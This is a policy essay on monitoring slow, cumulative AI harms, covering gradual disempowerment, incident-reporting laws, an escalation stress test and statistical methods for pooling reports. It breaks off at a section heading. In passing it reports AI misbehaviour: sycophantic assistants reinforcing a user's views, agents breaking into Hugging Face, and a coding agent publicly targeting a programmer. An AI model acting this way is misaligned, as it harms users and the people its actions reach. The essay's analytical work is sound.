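# Tripwires for slow, cumulative harms from AI

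## What slow, cumulative AI harms are and what a tripwire must do

A cumulative harm arises when many small effects add up or reinforce one another, and no single event reveals it. Suppose a woman falls out with a friend and asks an AI assistant whether the quarrel proves that people cannot be trusted. The assistant sympathizes and offers a plausible reading of what happened, which breaks no content rule. She feels better and asks again the next day, and most days after that. Within a few months, the assistant's memory holds the explanations she has accepted, its reassurance fits her increasingly closely, and they no longer discuss other readings of the quarrel. A reviewer checking the replies individually would still approve each one.

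*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a very similar case as a risk to investigate, without claiming that every assistant behaves this way. Similarly, doctors who always read scans with software may lose the ability to read them without it. If a public office accepts a program's recommendation ten thousand times, it may reach a point where nobody there really makes the decision. According to Computer Weekly's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report warned that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and memory. Some of these harms are standing conditions, meaning that they are mild and ongoing and have no start date that an incident report could record.

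One proposed remedy is a tripwire, a condition on monitored data, fixed in advance, that obliges a named party to respond once the data meet it. The tripwire is meant to prompt a response while people can still undo the harm. How realistic that is depends a good deal on how the harm builds up.

### How small effects build up

The simplest way slow harms accumulate is that small risks add up across many users. Suppose each month of using an assistant carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading someone to drop a medical treatment that works. No user could notice a risk that small, and no single clinic would see a pattern, but among 100 million users it would affect 10,000 people a month. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares this kind of accumulation to greenhouse gases, where each emission looks minor. Purely additive harm, as in the medical example, is proportional to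 exposure (the number of opportunities for the harm to occur), so halving use roughly halves the harm.

With feedback, harm no longer grows in that proportion. In the quarrel, each reply shapes the next question, which shapes the next reply. Categories of harm can also feed into one another. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) considers disinformation, cyberattacks, falling wages and several other harms, and argues that their interaction could make the total much worse than the sum of the parts. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study. If it is right, forecasts that extend last year's growth will underestimate the damage.

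Harm can also build up because the means of reversing it disappear. An insurer that hands its claims decisions to software can take them back a month later, while its former claims staff still work in the building. Ten years later those people have retired, nobody has trained successors, and the contracts and budgets all assume automated decisions. The software may make as many mistakes as it did at the start, but returning to human decisions is now much harder. The harm has become structural, meaning it is difficult or impossible to reverse because institutions, skills or markets have reorganised around its cause.

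*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar test to civilisation as a whole. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means to restore it. Delegation alone does not qualify, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules. A monitor therefore has to track both the damage so far and, separately, the remaining ability to undo it, neither of which the insurer's error rate would have shown.

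### Gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument that such changes could end very badly. Its premise is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this need has pushed them towards public schooling and wider political rights. That pressure is weaker in rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income, so they depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them.

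People steer institutions openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need their labour. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens both kinds of influence as it replaces human work. A strike loses its force when the employer can use machines instead. A government that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens educated or represented. This can happen without any AI system scheming. Firms and states each follow their own local incentives, and those that keep people in the loop lose ground to those that do not.

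Two further steps make the process hard to stop. First, once people expect machines to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skill, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. The skill can start to decay before the automation arrives, making the takeover more likely and more necessary. Second, a remedy in one system can shift the problem to another. If the state redistributes AI wealth to people who have lost their wages, it relieves their poverty but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. In the milder version of the scenario, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, so GDP and household income would look fine throughout. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects this society-wide process to disempowerment within single chatbot conversations.

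The main criticism comes from Jedlička (2026), who objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out feedback that would slow things down, such as political mobilisation, open conflict or dislike of the technology, and so depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, but it is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss checks and balances and argue that these can backfire. It also does little to weaken the case for monitoring, because societies have to notice a change before they can push back, and a slow change that leaves incomes intact is hard to notice.

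Kasirzadeh raises a similar worry about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. The usual picture, which she calls decisive, is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, whose damage spreads through nearly everything at once. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary AI systems each do local damage that spreads along particular connections between sectors. These smaller disruptions gradually wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her example is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic upheaval and lost rights. A cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents, and weakened states fail to coordinate a response.

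Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires a trigger to set off a collapse, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that can become complete without a collapse. Tripwires for both would have to track how well institutions absorb shocks and how much say people still have in them.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small, interacting effects. She answers that this complexity is a reason to build targeted monitoring, with separate bodies that watch particular sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. She explains why monitoring would be valuable but doesn't show that it would work, and she leaves the question of where critical thresholds lie to other research.

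### Why these harms are hard to see

Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use. It happens when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. They trace it to three difficulties.

The first difficulty in their account is salience. An investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a slow shift in someone's confidence, or in their willingness to hear another view, leaves nothing comparable to copy. The second is attribution. If a man becomes more isolated while he talks to a chatbot, the chatbot may be causing the isolation, he may have turned to it because he was already lonely, or both may be true. The third is measurement. A test of outputs has a target behaviour and a scoring rule, but a study of changes in people needs someone to choose the outcome, the duration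 and the baseline (the reference level for later comparisons). An average can hide a subgroup that is doing badly, but searching through subgroups until one looks bad produces false findings.

The person in the conversation is often poorly placed to notice these harms. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that some harms from assistants are visible only in aggregate, to the developer, and that a duty of care therefore obliges the developer to find out about them, so not knowing is already a breach. Li and colleagues would limit this duty, because detecting a pattern can require sensitive personal history, and a safety system that collects it without restraint creates a new risk.

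They are just as firm that repeated use is not itself harm, since people also learn by repetition and advice is supposed to change what people do. The studies they cite had mixed results. In one, AI companions brought momentary relief from loneliness over a week of use. In another, three weeks with a sycophantic assistant (one that agrees too readily) affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. A four-week trial found no significant effect of the type of chatbot or conversation that the researchers assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but the researchers had not randomised the amount of use, so people who were already struggling may have used it more. A tripwire based on hours of use would fire for many people whom the assistant helps. A tripwire needs a specified bad outcome and some reason to think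 that AI use contributes to it.

### Tripwires in AI policy so far

In AI policy, "tripwire" has mostly had a narrower meaning. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, used it for the "if" half of an if-then commitment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to ensure this. Karnofsky wanted each tripwire capability to come with a plausible account of how it could do damage, call for safeguards that are difficult to build, be testable, and seem likely to arrive fairly soon. The potential damage had to include a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.

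Six candidates came out of this:

- guiding a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon
- greatly improving a state's chemical or biological weapons programme
- greatly improving a state's cyber operations
- finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities far faster
- making professional persuasion far cheaper for the same effect
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research itself

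Persuasion is the closest of these to a slow, diffuse harm. Even there, the proposed test is for experts to try to beat the usual cost per changed vote with an AI-based campaign, and to check the result on volunteers in a randomised experiment. This measures what a determined professional can get out of a model, but not how several years of ordinary conversation with AI affect public opinion.

Commitments of this kind spread quickly from Anthropic to 11 other companies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. But Anthropic (2026) reported that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it anticipated. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet the tests were too weak to show that the risk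 was high. A laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. The company moved its own commitments towards public goals and regular risk reports, and kept a map from capabilities to safeguards as a recommendation for the whole industry. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains that structure.

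Tests before release cannot fully detect cumulative harms, which is a more basic problem than ambiguity. Testers can look for a capability in the model itself, in an afternoon or a month, but a cumulative harm also depends on how many people use the model, for how long, what they stop doing as a result, and what their employers and schools rearrange around it. A model that is harmless with a thousand users can do considerable harm with a hundred million. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that dependency and the displacement of skills accumulate over months of interaction, so a fixed checklist of acceptable content, applied before release, cannot detect them even in principle. A long trial with volunteers could catch some of these harms, but it would have to last as long as they take to develop, and it could not reproduce changes across a whole profession, such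 as an end to training juniors.

Monitoring after release is the obvious answer, but it is still rare. Williams and Scurrell report that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for it.

### Alarms, and how to judge them

Threshold triggers and trend alarms are rules for when to sound an alarm. A threshold trigger fires when a measure reaches a set level, and a trend alarm fires when a measure shows a sustained change, whatever its level. A leading indicator is a measure that tends to change before the harm does. Either rule can be applied to a leading indicator, so a regulator doesn't have to pick just one of the three, although discussions of monitoring often list them as if they were alternatives.

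Take an imaginary hospital where doctors read scans with AI and the worry is that they will lose the skill of reading them alone. The hospital could test the harm directly, by having doctors read a sample of scans without the software. It could also count how many unaided scans its trainees read, on the theory that practice falls before skill does. With made-up numbers, that gives four possible alarms:

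| | Threshold trigger | Trend alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure of the harm:** tumours missed without AI | Fires when doctors miss more than 12% | Fires when the miss rate has risen for four quarters running |
| **Leading indicator:** unaided scans per trainee | Fires below 500 a year | Fires when the number has fallen for four quarters running |

Whichever of these the hospital picks, its usefulness depends on three quantities. Li and colleagues mention the most familiar concern, that a detector's false alarms and missed cases both matter. The false-alarm rate is how often the alarm fires when nothing has changed. At a 1% chance per month, a single measure produces a false alarm about once every eight years. A regulator that watches 200 measures at that rate will average two a month, and its staff may well stop reading them.

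Detection delay is the time between the start of a real change and the alarm. Part of it comes from the source of the data. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) points out that experts take months or years to revise their lists of AI harms, while complaints on social media appear as soon as the people affected choose to post. Using those complaints speeds up the detection of harms that people notice, but it helps much less with the woman and her quarrel, because she has no complaint. The rest of the delay comes from the alarm rule. With the same data, a rule that gives fewer false alarms generally takes longer to detect a real change. If the hospital waits for eight bad quarters instead of four, it will have fewer false alarms but learn of a real decline a year later.

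Lead time is the time between the alarm and the point after which the harm is hard to reverse. Suppose that unaided practice at the hospital starts to fall in month 0, and that the last doctors able to teach the skill retire in month 72. An alarm on practice that fires in month 14 has a detection delay of 14 months and a lead time of 58 months. Now suppose the hospital tracks only missed tumours, and the miss rate does not begin to rise until month 36. An alarm that fires 14 months after that rise begins goes off in month 50, which leaves 22 months. If training a new group of teachers takes four years, only the alarm on practice leaves enough time, although both alarms were accurate.

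For most AI harms, nobody knows when the equivalent of the hospital's month 72 will come. Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which the loss of human influence becomes critical among the open research questions. Until that point is known, the practical course is to set the alarm according to how long the repair would take. The hospital knows roughly when its teachers will retire and how long it takes to train new ones, so it can set the alarm early enough to train replacements before then.

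## What incident reports catch, what they miss and how they can be pooled

Most of the data governments now collect on AI harms comes from incident reports, in which a company, a user or a journalist describes something that went wrong. These reports suit events with a specific date and victim. Slow harms usually have neither, but reading many weak reports together may still reveal traces of them.

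### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers companies that supply high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 55 covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Both use the term "serious incident", which the European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

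- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act sets a shorter reporting deadline for a "widespread infringement". This is the Act's closest category to thinly spread harm, because it concerns the collective interests of people in several member states. But it requires an act or omission that breaks EU law protecting individuals, and an assistant that sides with its user in a quarrel probably doesn't break any such law.

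In the United States, the rules come from the states. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes three state laws. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". Two later laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, use essentially the same definition but set a shorter deadline.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Applies from |
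|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
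| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

For Article 55, a voluntary Code of Practice turns "undue delay" into limits of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

Article 73's duty to report took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 delayed the rules on which systems count as high-risk. The marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that these rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the duty covers few systems. Even afterwards, a system already on the market by then generally stays outside the Act unless its maker significantly changes the design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This leaves out many of the systems that have been in use longest,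 where slow harms have had the most time to build up.

The imaginary hospital from the previous section would get little help from Article 73 in any case. Its scan-reading software would be a medical device. Medical devices have their own reporting rules, so Article 73 requires reports about them only for breaches of fundamental rights.

California's law is more exact about quantities. Part of its definition applies only to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If every doctor in a country missed one extra tumour a year, the total harm could exceed those limits without any single incident coming near them.

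The definitions seem too narrow even for sudden harms. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta think it unclear whether the company had to report, because the attack arguably caused none of the four outcomes in the Act. GovAI recommends that the laws also cover near misses and incidents during training and internal use. That would catch more break-ins, but slow harms don't produce near misses either.

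Both EU regimes also require companies to monitor their products after release. This seems better suited to slow harms than incident reporting, but neither regime prescribes a method of analysis. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 72*, suppliers of high-risk systems must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" for as long as the system is in use. Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice sets a similar requirement for general-purpose developers. A company can comply with either without naming a baseline or deciding how large a change would count as a problem. Article 72's stated aim is to check that the system still meets the Act's technical requirements, and a system can meet all of them while its users lose a skill. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, and could still include a method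 in them.

### Public databases

Three public collections gather incidents that no law requires anyone to report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in news coverage. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and from experts, and accepts alleged harms as well as confirmed ones. Researchers at MIT run a tracker that uses a language model to rate each incident in that database from its reports, in 13 categories of harm and on five levels from negligible to catastrophic.

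The MIT group added psychological harm and "epistemic harm" (roughly, damage to what people know and how they reason) to an older list, so some slow harms would fit the tracker's categories. But the tracker rates one incident at a time, and MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* states that it therefore "does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events", giving labour displacement as the example. It also warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample. A news-based monitor has a related problem, because it only includes events that interested a journalist. A rise in any of these counts could mean more harm, more use of AI or more press attention.

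### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether reporting criteria would detect the incidents they exist to detect. They built a set of criteria out of current AI laws and older regimes in public health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety, then ran ten incidents through it. An assessor works through eight questions in order:

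1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion, such as one for military use, apply?
3. Is it one of a few types that always escalate, namely help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control over a model?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents within a set period? If so, the assessor treats them all as one.
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
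6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a way of failing that other systems or countries share?

The answers lead to one of three decisions. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. Gomez and colleagues then varied the details of each case, such as the number of countries or the data available from the developer, to see where the decision would change.

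| Incident | Decision |
|---|---|
| State-linked hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of Grok create sexualised images of people without consent, on a mass scale | Escalate |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users at several companies suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its code | Alert |
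| Police in India stop an alleged ricin plot; AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| An army reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later commits a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence runs influence campaigns with AI-written news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of over 280 websites seeds AI training data with propaganda | Escalate |

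The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a traceable cause, such as the espionage campaign. The Grok images and the psychological harm were harder to assess. For a single image or conversation, the assessors could not tell whether the harm would have happened without the AI, which is the usual test of causation. Both cases met the criteria because, under question 4, the assessors could treat a huge number of small events as one.

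I̶t is worth looking at how they got through, though.

 

Gomez and colleagues report that both cases passed the severity step, although neither reached level 4 in any single category by the scale's own quantified descriptions. Each scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add those scores up. It also has no description that fits emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Both cases seem to have passed because of the assessors' judgement, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might judge differently.

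None of the ten incidents involves a lost professional skill or a gradual transfer of decisions to machines, so the test provides no direct evidence on either. I would be surprised if either did better than the psychological harm, which came with reported hospitalisations and deaths, and with figures that OpenAI chose to publish.

### Why the triggers miss slow harms

Gomez and colleagues trace the failures to three layers, each of which depends on the one before it. Someone has to hold the data, then there has to be a definition of what counts as harm and how to score it, and only then can a trigger fire. If no severity scale covers emotional dependence, for example, legislators cannot set a threshold for it. Gomez and colleagues also find four design patterns in current rules that lead to under-detection.

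Many reporting triggers require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, for instance, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Yet a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. International health rules avoid this problem for smallpox by requiring countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case. Gomez and colleagues would copy that approach where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the risk and the harm. The approach helps little with slow harms, because the time to intervene is long and a single case reveals almost nothing.

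Current rules also assess each incident alone, and this second weakness matters much more for cumulative harms. At the peak, Grok users were creating about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One such image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while all of them together might score 4 or 5. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. The AI Act mentions risks that spread "at scale across the value chain", but sets out no procedure for finding patterns.

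Other limits are hard for anyone to test. Before a company can report a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, it has to work out which obligations apply, what would breach each one, and how a breach would show up in its own data. California's limits of 50 casualties and $1 billion are easy to test but very high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but reaches neither limit.

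The remaining pattern is that reporting rules assume a distinct event with a start and an end, which doesn't fit standing conditions. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. If a regulator applied question 6, which asks whether the harm crosses borders, the answer would be yes every week, because the users live almost everywhere. The alarm would stay on permanently if the regulator accepted that answer as a trigger, and stay off if it excluded standing conditions. Either way, the alarm wouldn't show whether things were getting worse.

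Gomez and colleagues describe standing conditions as harms that are already happening, but the 500,000 figure counts people who show risk factors. Some of them would have shown the same signs without a chatbot, and the figure alone cannot show how many. Gomez and colleagues do not discuss this weakness, but it is another reason to accept their conclusion that the useful trigger is an abnormal change in a harm's rate, severity or distribution, an approach they call tolerance-based monitoring.

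### Grouping incidents by cause

European finance already has a rule for adding small incidents together. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and similar firms to report major failures of their computer systems. According to Gomez and colleagues, its reporting thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in two or more member states, and losses above €100,000.

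Firms also have to check whether smaller failures add up to a major incident. Under the detailed rules from 2024, repeated incidents count as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, they have the same apparent root cause, and together they meet the criteria. Suppose a faulty update takes a bank's payment system down three times, for nine hours each time. No single outage passes the 24-hour limit, but the three last 27 hours in total, so the bank has to assess them together.

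Question 4 in the stress test adapts this rule to AI. It covers technical, capability and contextual root causes, each with its own time window. The Grok images are easy to group because they all came from one feature of one product. Slow harms are harder to group than the bank's outages, which the bank logs and its engineers can trace to a faulty update. Nobody logs the conversations in which an assistant agreed too readily, and the cause of a person's growing isolation is often disputed.

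Some patterns also don't appear in company data. Gomez and colleagues note that intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns. Even complete data sharing among AI developers would not have revealed them.

### Pooling reports by who sends them

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to pool reports without first agreeing on a cause. The method tests whether any group of users sends more than its share of the reports. This test can run continuously and still have a known false-alarm rate.

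The analyst first lists the groups to watch and finds out what share of all users each group makes up. Call this share $\mu_G^0$ for group $G$, and call the group's share of reports $\mu_G$. The analyst also picks a factor $\beta$, the degree of over-representation that would be worrying. For every group, the test compares two hypotheses:

$$H_0: \mu_G < \beta\mu_G^0 \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: \mu_G > \beta\mu_G^0$$

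If people under 25 make up 10% of an assistant's users and $\beta$ is 2, the test is whether they send more than 20% of the reports.

Reports arrive one at a time, and the analyst wants to know as soon as possible. Repeating an ordinary significance test after each report would be a mistake. Every look is another chance to be fooled by luck, and with enough looks a false alarm becomes almost certain. Dai and colleagues avoid this with what they call a betting-style test. Imagine a gambler who starts with one euro and bets, before each report, that it will come from the group. The odds are fair if the group's true share of reports is exactly $\beta\mu_G^0$. The test tracks $\omega_t$, the logarithm of the gambler's money after report number $t$, which starts at zero and changes as follows:

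$$\omega_t = \omega_{t-1} + \ln\left(1 + \lambda_t\,(x_t - \beta\mu_G^0)\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. The size of the bet is $\lambda_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that an algorithm adjusts based on earlier reports. In the example with the under-25s, a bet of 0.5 multiplies the money by 1.4 when a young user reports and by 0.9 when someone else does. If young users send exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. If they send a smaller share, the gambler loses on average. The money tends to grow only if they send more than 20%.

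The analyst flags the group once

$$\omega_t \geq \ln\left(\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of groups and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. With 29 groups and an $\alpha$ of 10%, the gambler has to turn one euro into 290. A result known as Ville's inequality guarantees that, in a game that is fair or worse, the chance of ever doing so is at most 1 in 290. Across 29 groups those chances add up to at most 10%, however long the test runs and however often the analyst looks.

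Dividing the error among the groups in this way is a Bonferroni correction. Suppose the under-25s really send 40% of reports and the bet stays at 0.5. Then $\omega$ rises by about 0.07 per report on average, and it takes roughly 80 reports to reach the threshold for 29 groups. Watching 290 groups instead would add only about 32 reports. An analyst can therefore watch many groups at once, which is useful when nobody knows in advance who is at risk.

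### From more reports to more harm

A group can be over-represented in incident reports because it suffers more harm or because it reports more readily. Dai and colleagues account for this by treating a group's over-representation, $\beta$, as its relative risk (how often it suffers the harm, compared with the average user) multiplied by its relative reporting rate (its ratio of reports to actual harms, compared with the average). If the group's relative reporting rate is at most $b$, its relative risk is at least $\beta/b$.

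In their example, no group over-reports by more than 25%, so $b$ is 1.25. The test then finds a group with at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports. Since 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, that group suffers the harm at least 40% more often than average.

The weak point is $b$, because the reports contain no information about it. If the group were 75% more likely to report than average, the same finding would be consistent with no extra harm. Estimating $b$ requires other data, such as a survey that asks a random sample of users whether they had the problem and whether they reported it.

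### Two trials on real data

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on a case where the answer is now known. Covid-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men. The United States collects reports of possible side effects in a national database. Reporting is voluntary for patients and mandatory for manufacturers and health professionals. Dai and colleagues took the reports that mentioned myocarditis, divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and ran the test on the reports in the order they arrived.

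With $\beta$ at 2, the betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Setting $\beta$ at 3 delayed the first flag only to 5 April, after 80 reports. A simpler test, which counts each group's reports and adds a margin for chance, flagged the men after 34 reports with an approximate margin and after 69 with a strict one. The error guarantee for the approximate margin holds only for large numbers of reports.

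These are impressive results for so few reports, and Dai and colleagues think the test might have found the problem with less data than researchers used. But they had some benefit of hindsight because they knew to search for myocarditis, although they point out that case studies published in early 2021 might have prompted the same search at the time. They lacked vaccination figures for each combination of age and sex, so they estimated them by multiplying the share for each age band by the share for each sex. Myocarditis is also much easier to detect than dependence on a chatbot, because it has a diagnosis, it tends to appear soon after the injection, and doctors know where to report it.

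The second, harder trial used 2019 data on about 183,000 people whom three large American lenders had refused a mortgage. The harm was a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and the 115 groups combined race, sex and age. No complaints database existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated one under three assumptions about who complains, shuffling the order of complaints 100 times for each. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting-style test flagged its first group, with that group's true relative risk in brackets.

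| $\beta$ | Applicants in better financial health complain more | Everyone refused complains | Applicants in worse financial health complain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98), in 99 of 100 runs | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The groups that the betting-style test flagged did suffer more unjustified refusals, even when many of the complaints came from people with a poor debt ratio. But raising $\beta$ from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test 11 to 26 times slower to flag groups. Dai and colleagues therefore advise starting with a low $\beta$ and raising it later, which their method allows without invalidating the error guarantee.

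The approximate counting test can flag groups that complain more but suffer hardly any more of the harm in question. With $\beta$ at 1.6, and with applicants in worse financial health complaining more, it needed only 271 reports to raise an alarm, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05. An authority that acted on that alarm would have directed its effort at the wrong people.

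### What pooled reports cannot show

The method could compare groups other than ages and sexes. Dai and colleagues mention that a group could be everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine. For AI, an analyst could similarly compare users of different model versions, or people whose assistant remembers past conversations with people whose assistant does not. If memory does worsen the quarrel described in the previous section, users with memory switched on might account for a disproportionate share of complaints about it. To test this, the analyst needs to know what share of all users has memory switched on, and usually only the developer has that figure.

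The test also assumes that reports arrive independently. Dai and colleagues say this assumption can be relaxed, but a social media campaign urging one group to complain would still raise that group's share of reports, even if harm had not changed.

A harm that nobody notices produces no reports, so pooling reports cannot reveal it. A doctor whose unaided skill is fading, for example, has no reason to complain while the software works. Reports can also mislead when only some of the people harmed are aware of it. Suppose experienced doctors notice that they are getting worse at reading scans, while trainees, who never learned to read them alone, notice nothing. Most reports will then come from the experienced doctors, although the trainees have been harmed more.

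The method also misses a harm that affects every group to the same degree. If all users become twice as dependent on their assistants and all are equally likely to report it, the number of reports doubles but each group's share stays the same. The test compares only shares, so it does not fire. The test is also limited for large groups, because a group that makes up 60% of users can never send twice its share of reports, which would be 120% of the total.

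Most existing systems for vaccines and medicines instead compare the current rate of a symptom with its historical rate. This can detect a rise that affects everyone, provided someone has recorded the historical rate and can separate a rise in harm from a rise in use. Gomez and colleagues judge that too few AI incidents have been recorded so far to provide a reliable baseline.

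## Choosing what to measure and separating harm from growth in use

A count of incidents can rise because the press pays more attention, people use AI more, or each use has become more dangerous. These causes call for different responses. If twice as many people use chatbots and the risk per person stays the same, hospitals and helplines will see twice as many cases.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate changes in harm from growth in use, using public data. The method borrows from epidemiology, where researchers have long worked with incomplete records and populations of unknown size. It estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, then divides harm by exposure to see whether each use has become more or less dangerous.

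### Asking a question with a countable answer

The method starts with a monitoring question in four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (what the analyst counts) and the timeframe. For the imaginary hospital, the question might be how many of the doctors who use AI to read scans fail an unaided reading test each year. Two analysts who started with only a general worry about deskilling could test different doctors or define failure differently without noticing.

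The analyst then estimates harm and exposure from the best evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence | Example or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Official filings on vehicle crashes |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Census ages and survey data, to estimate how many people encounter voice-clone fraud |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
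| 4 | No estimate | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree |

Confidence in the result depends on the weaker of the two estimates. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstaining, the fourth tier, as a finding. Without this rule, an analyst who found almost no data on a harm might report that there was almost no harm. The researchers could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks or deepfake scams, for instance, because attackers do not announce their attempts and nobody reports the ones that fail.

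If $H$ is the total harm in a period and $E$ the exposure, the harm per exposure is $\hat{H} = H/E$. The directions of $\hat{H}$ and $E$ together give one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: monitor closely | Escalating: respond urgently |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue the current strategy | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |

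### Chatbots and self-harm

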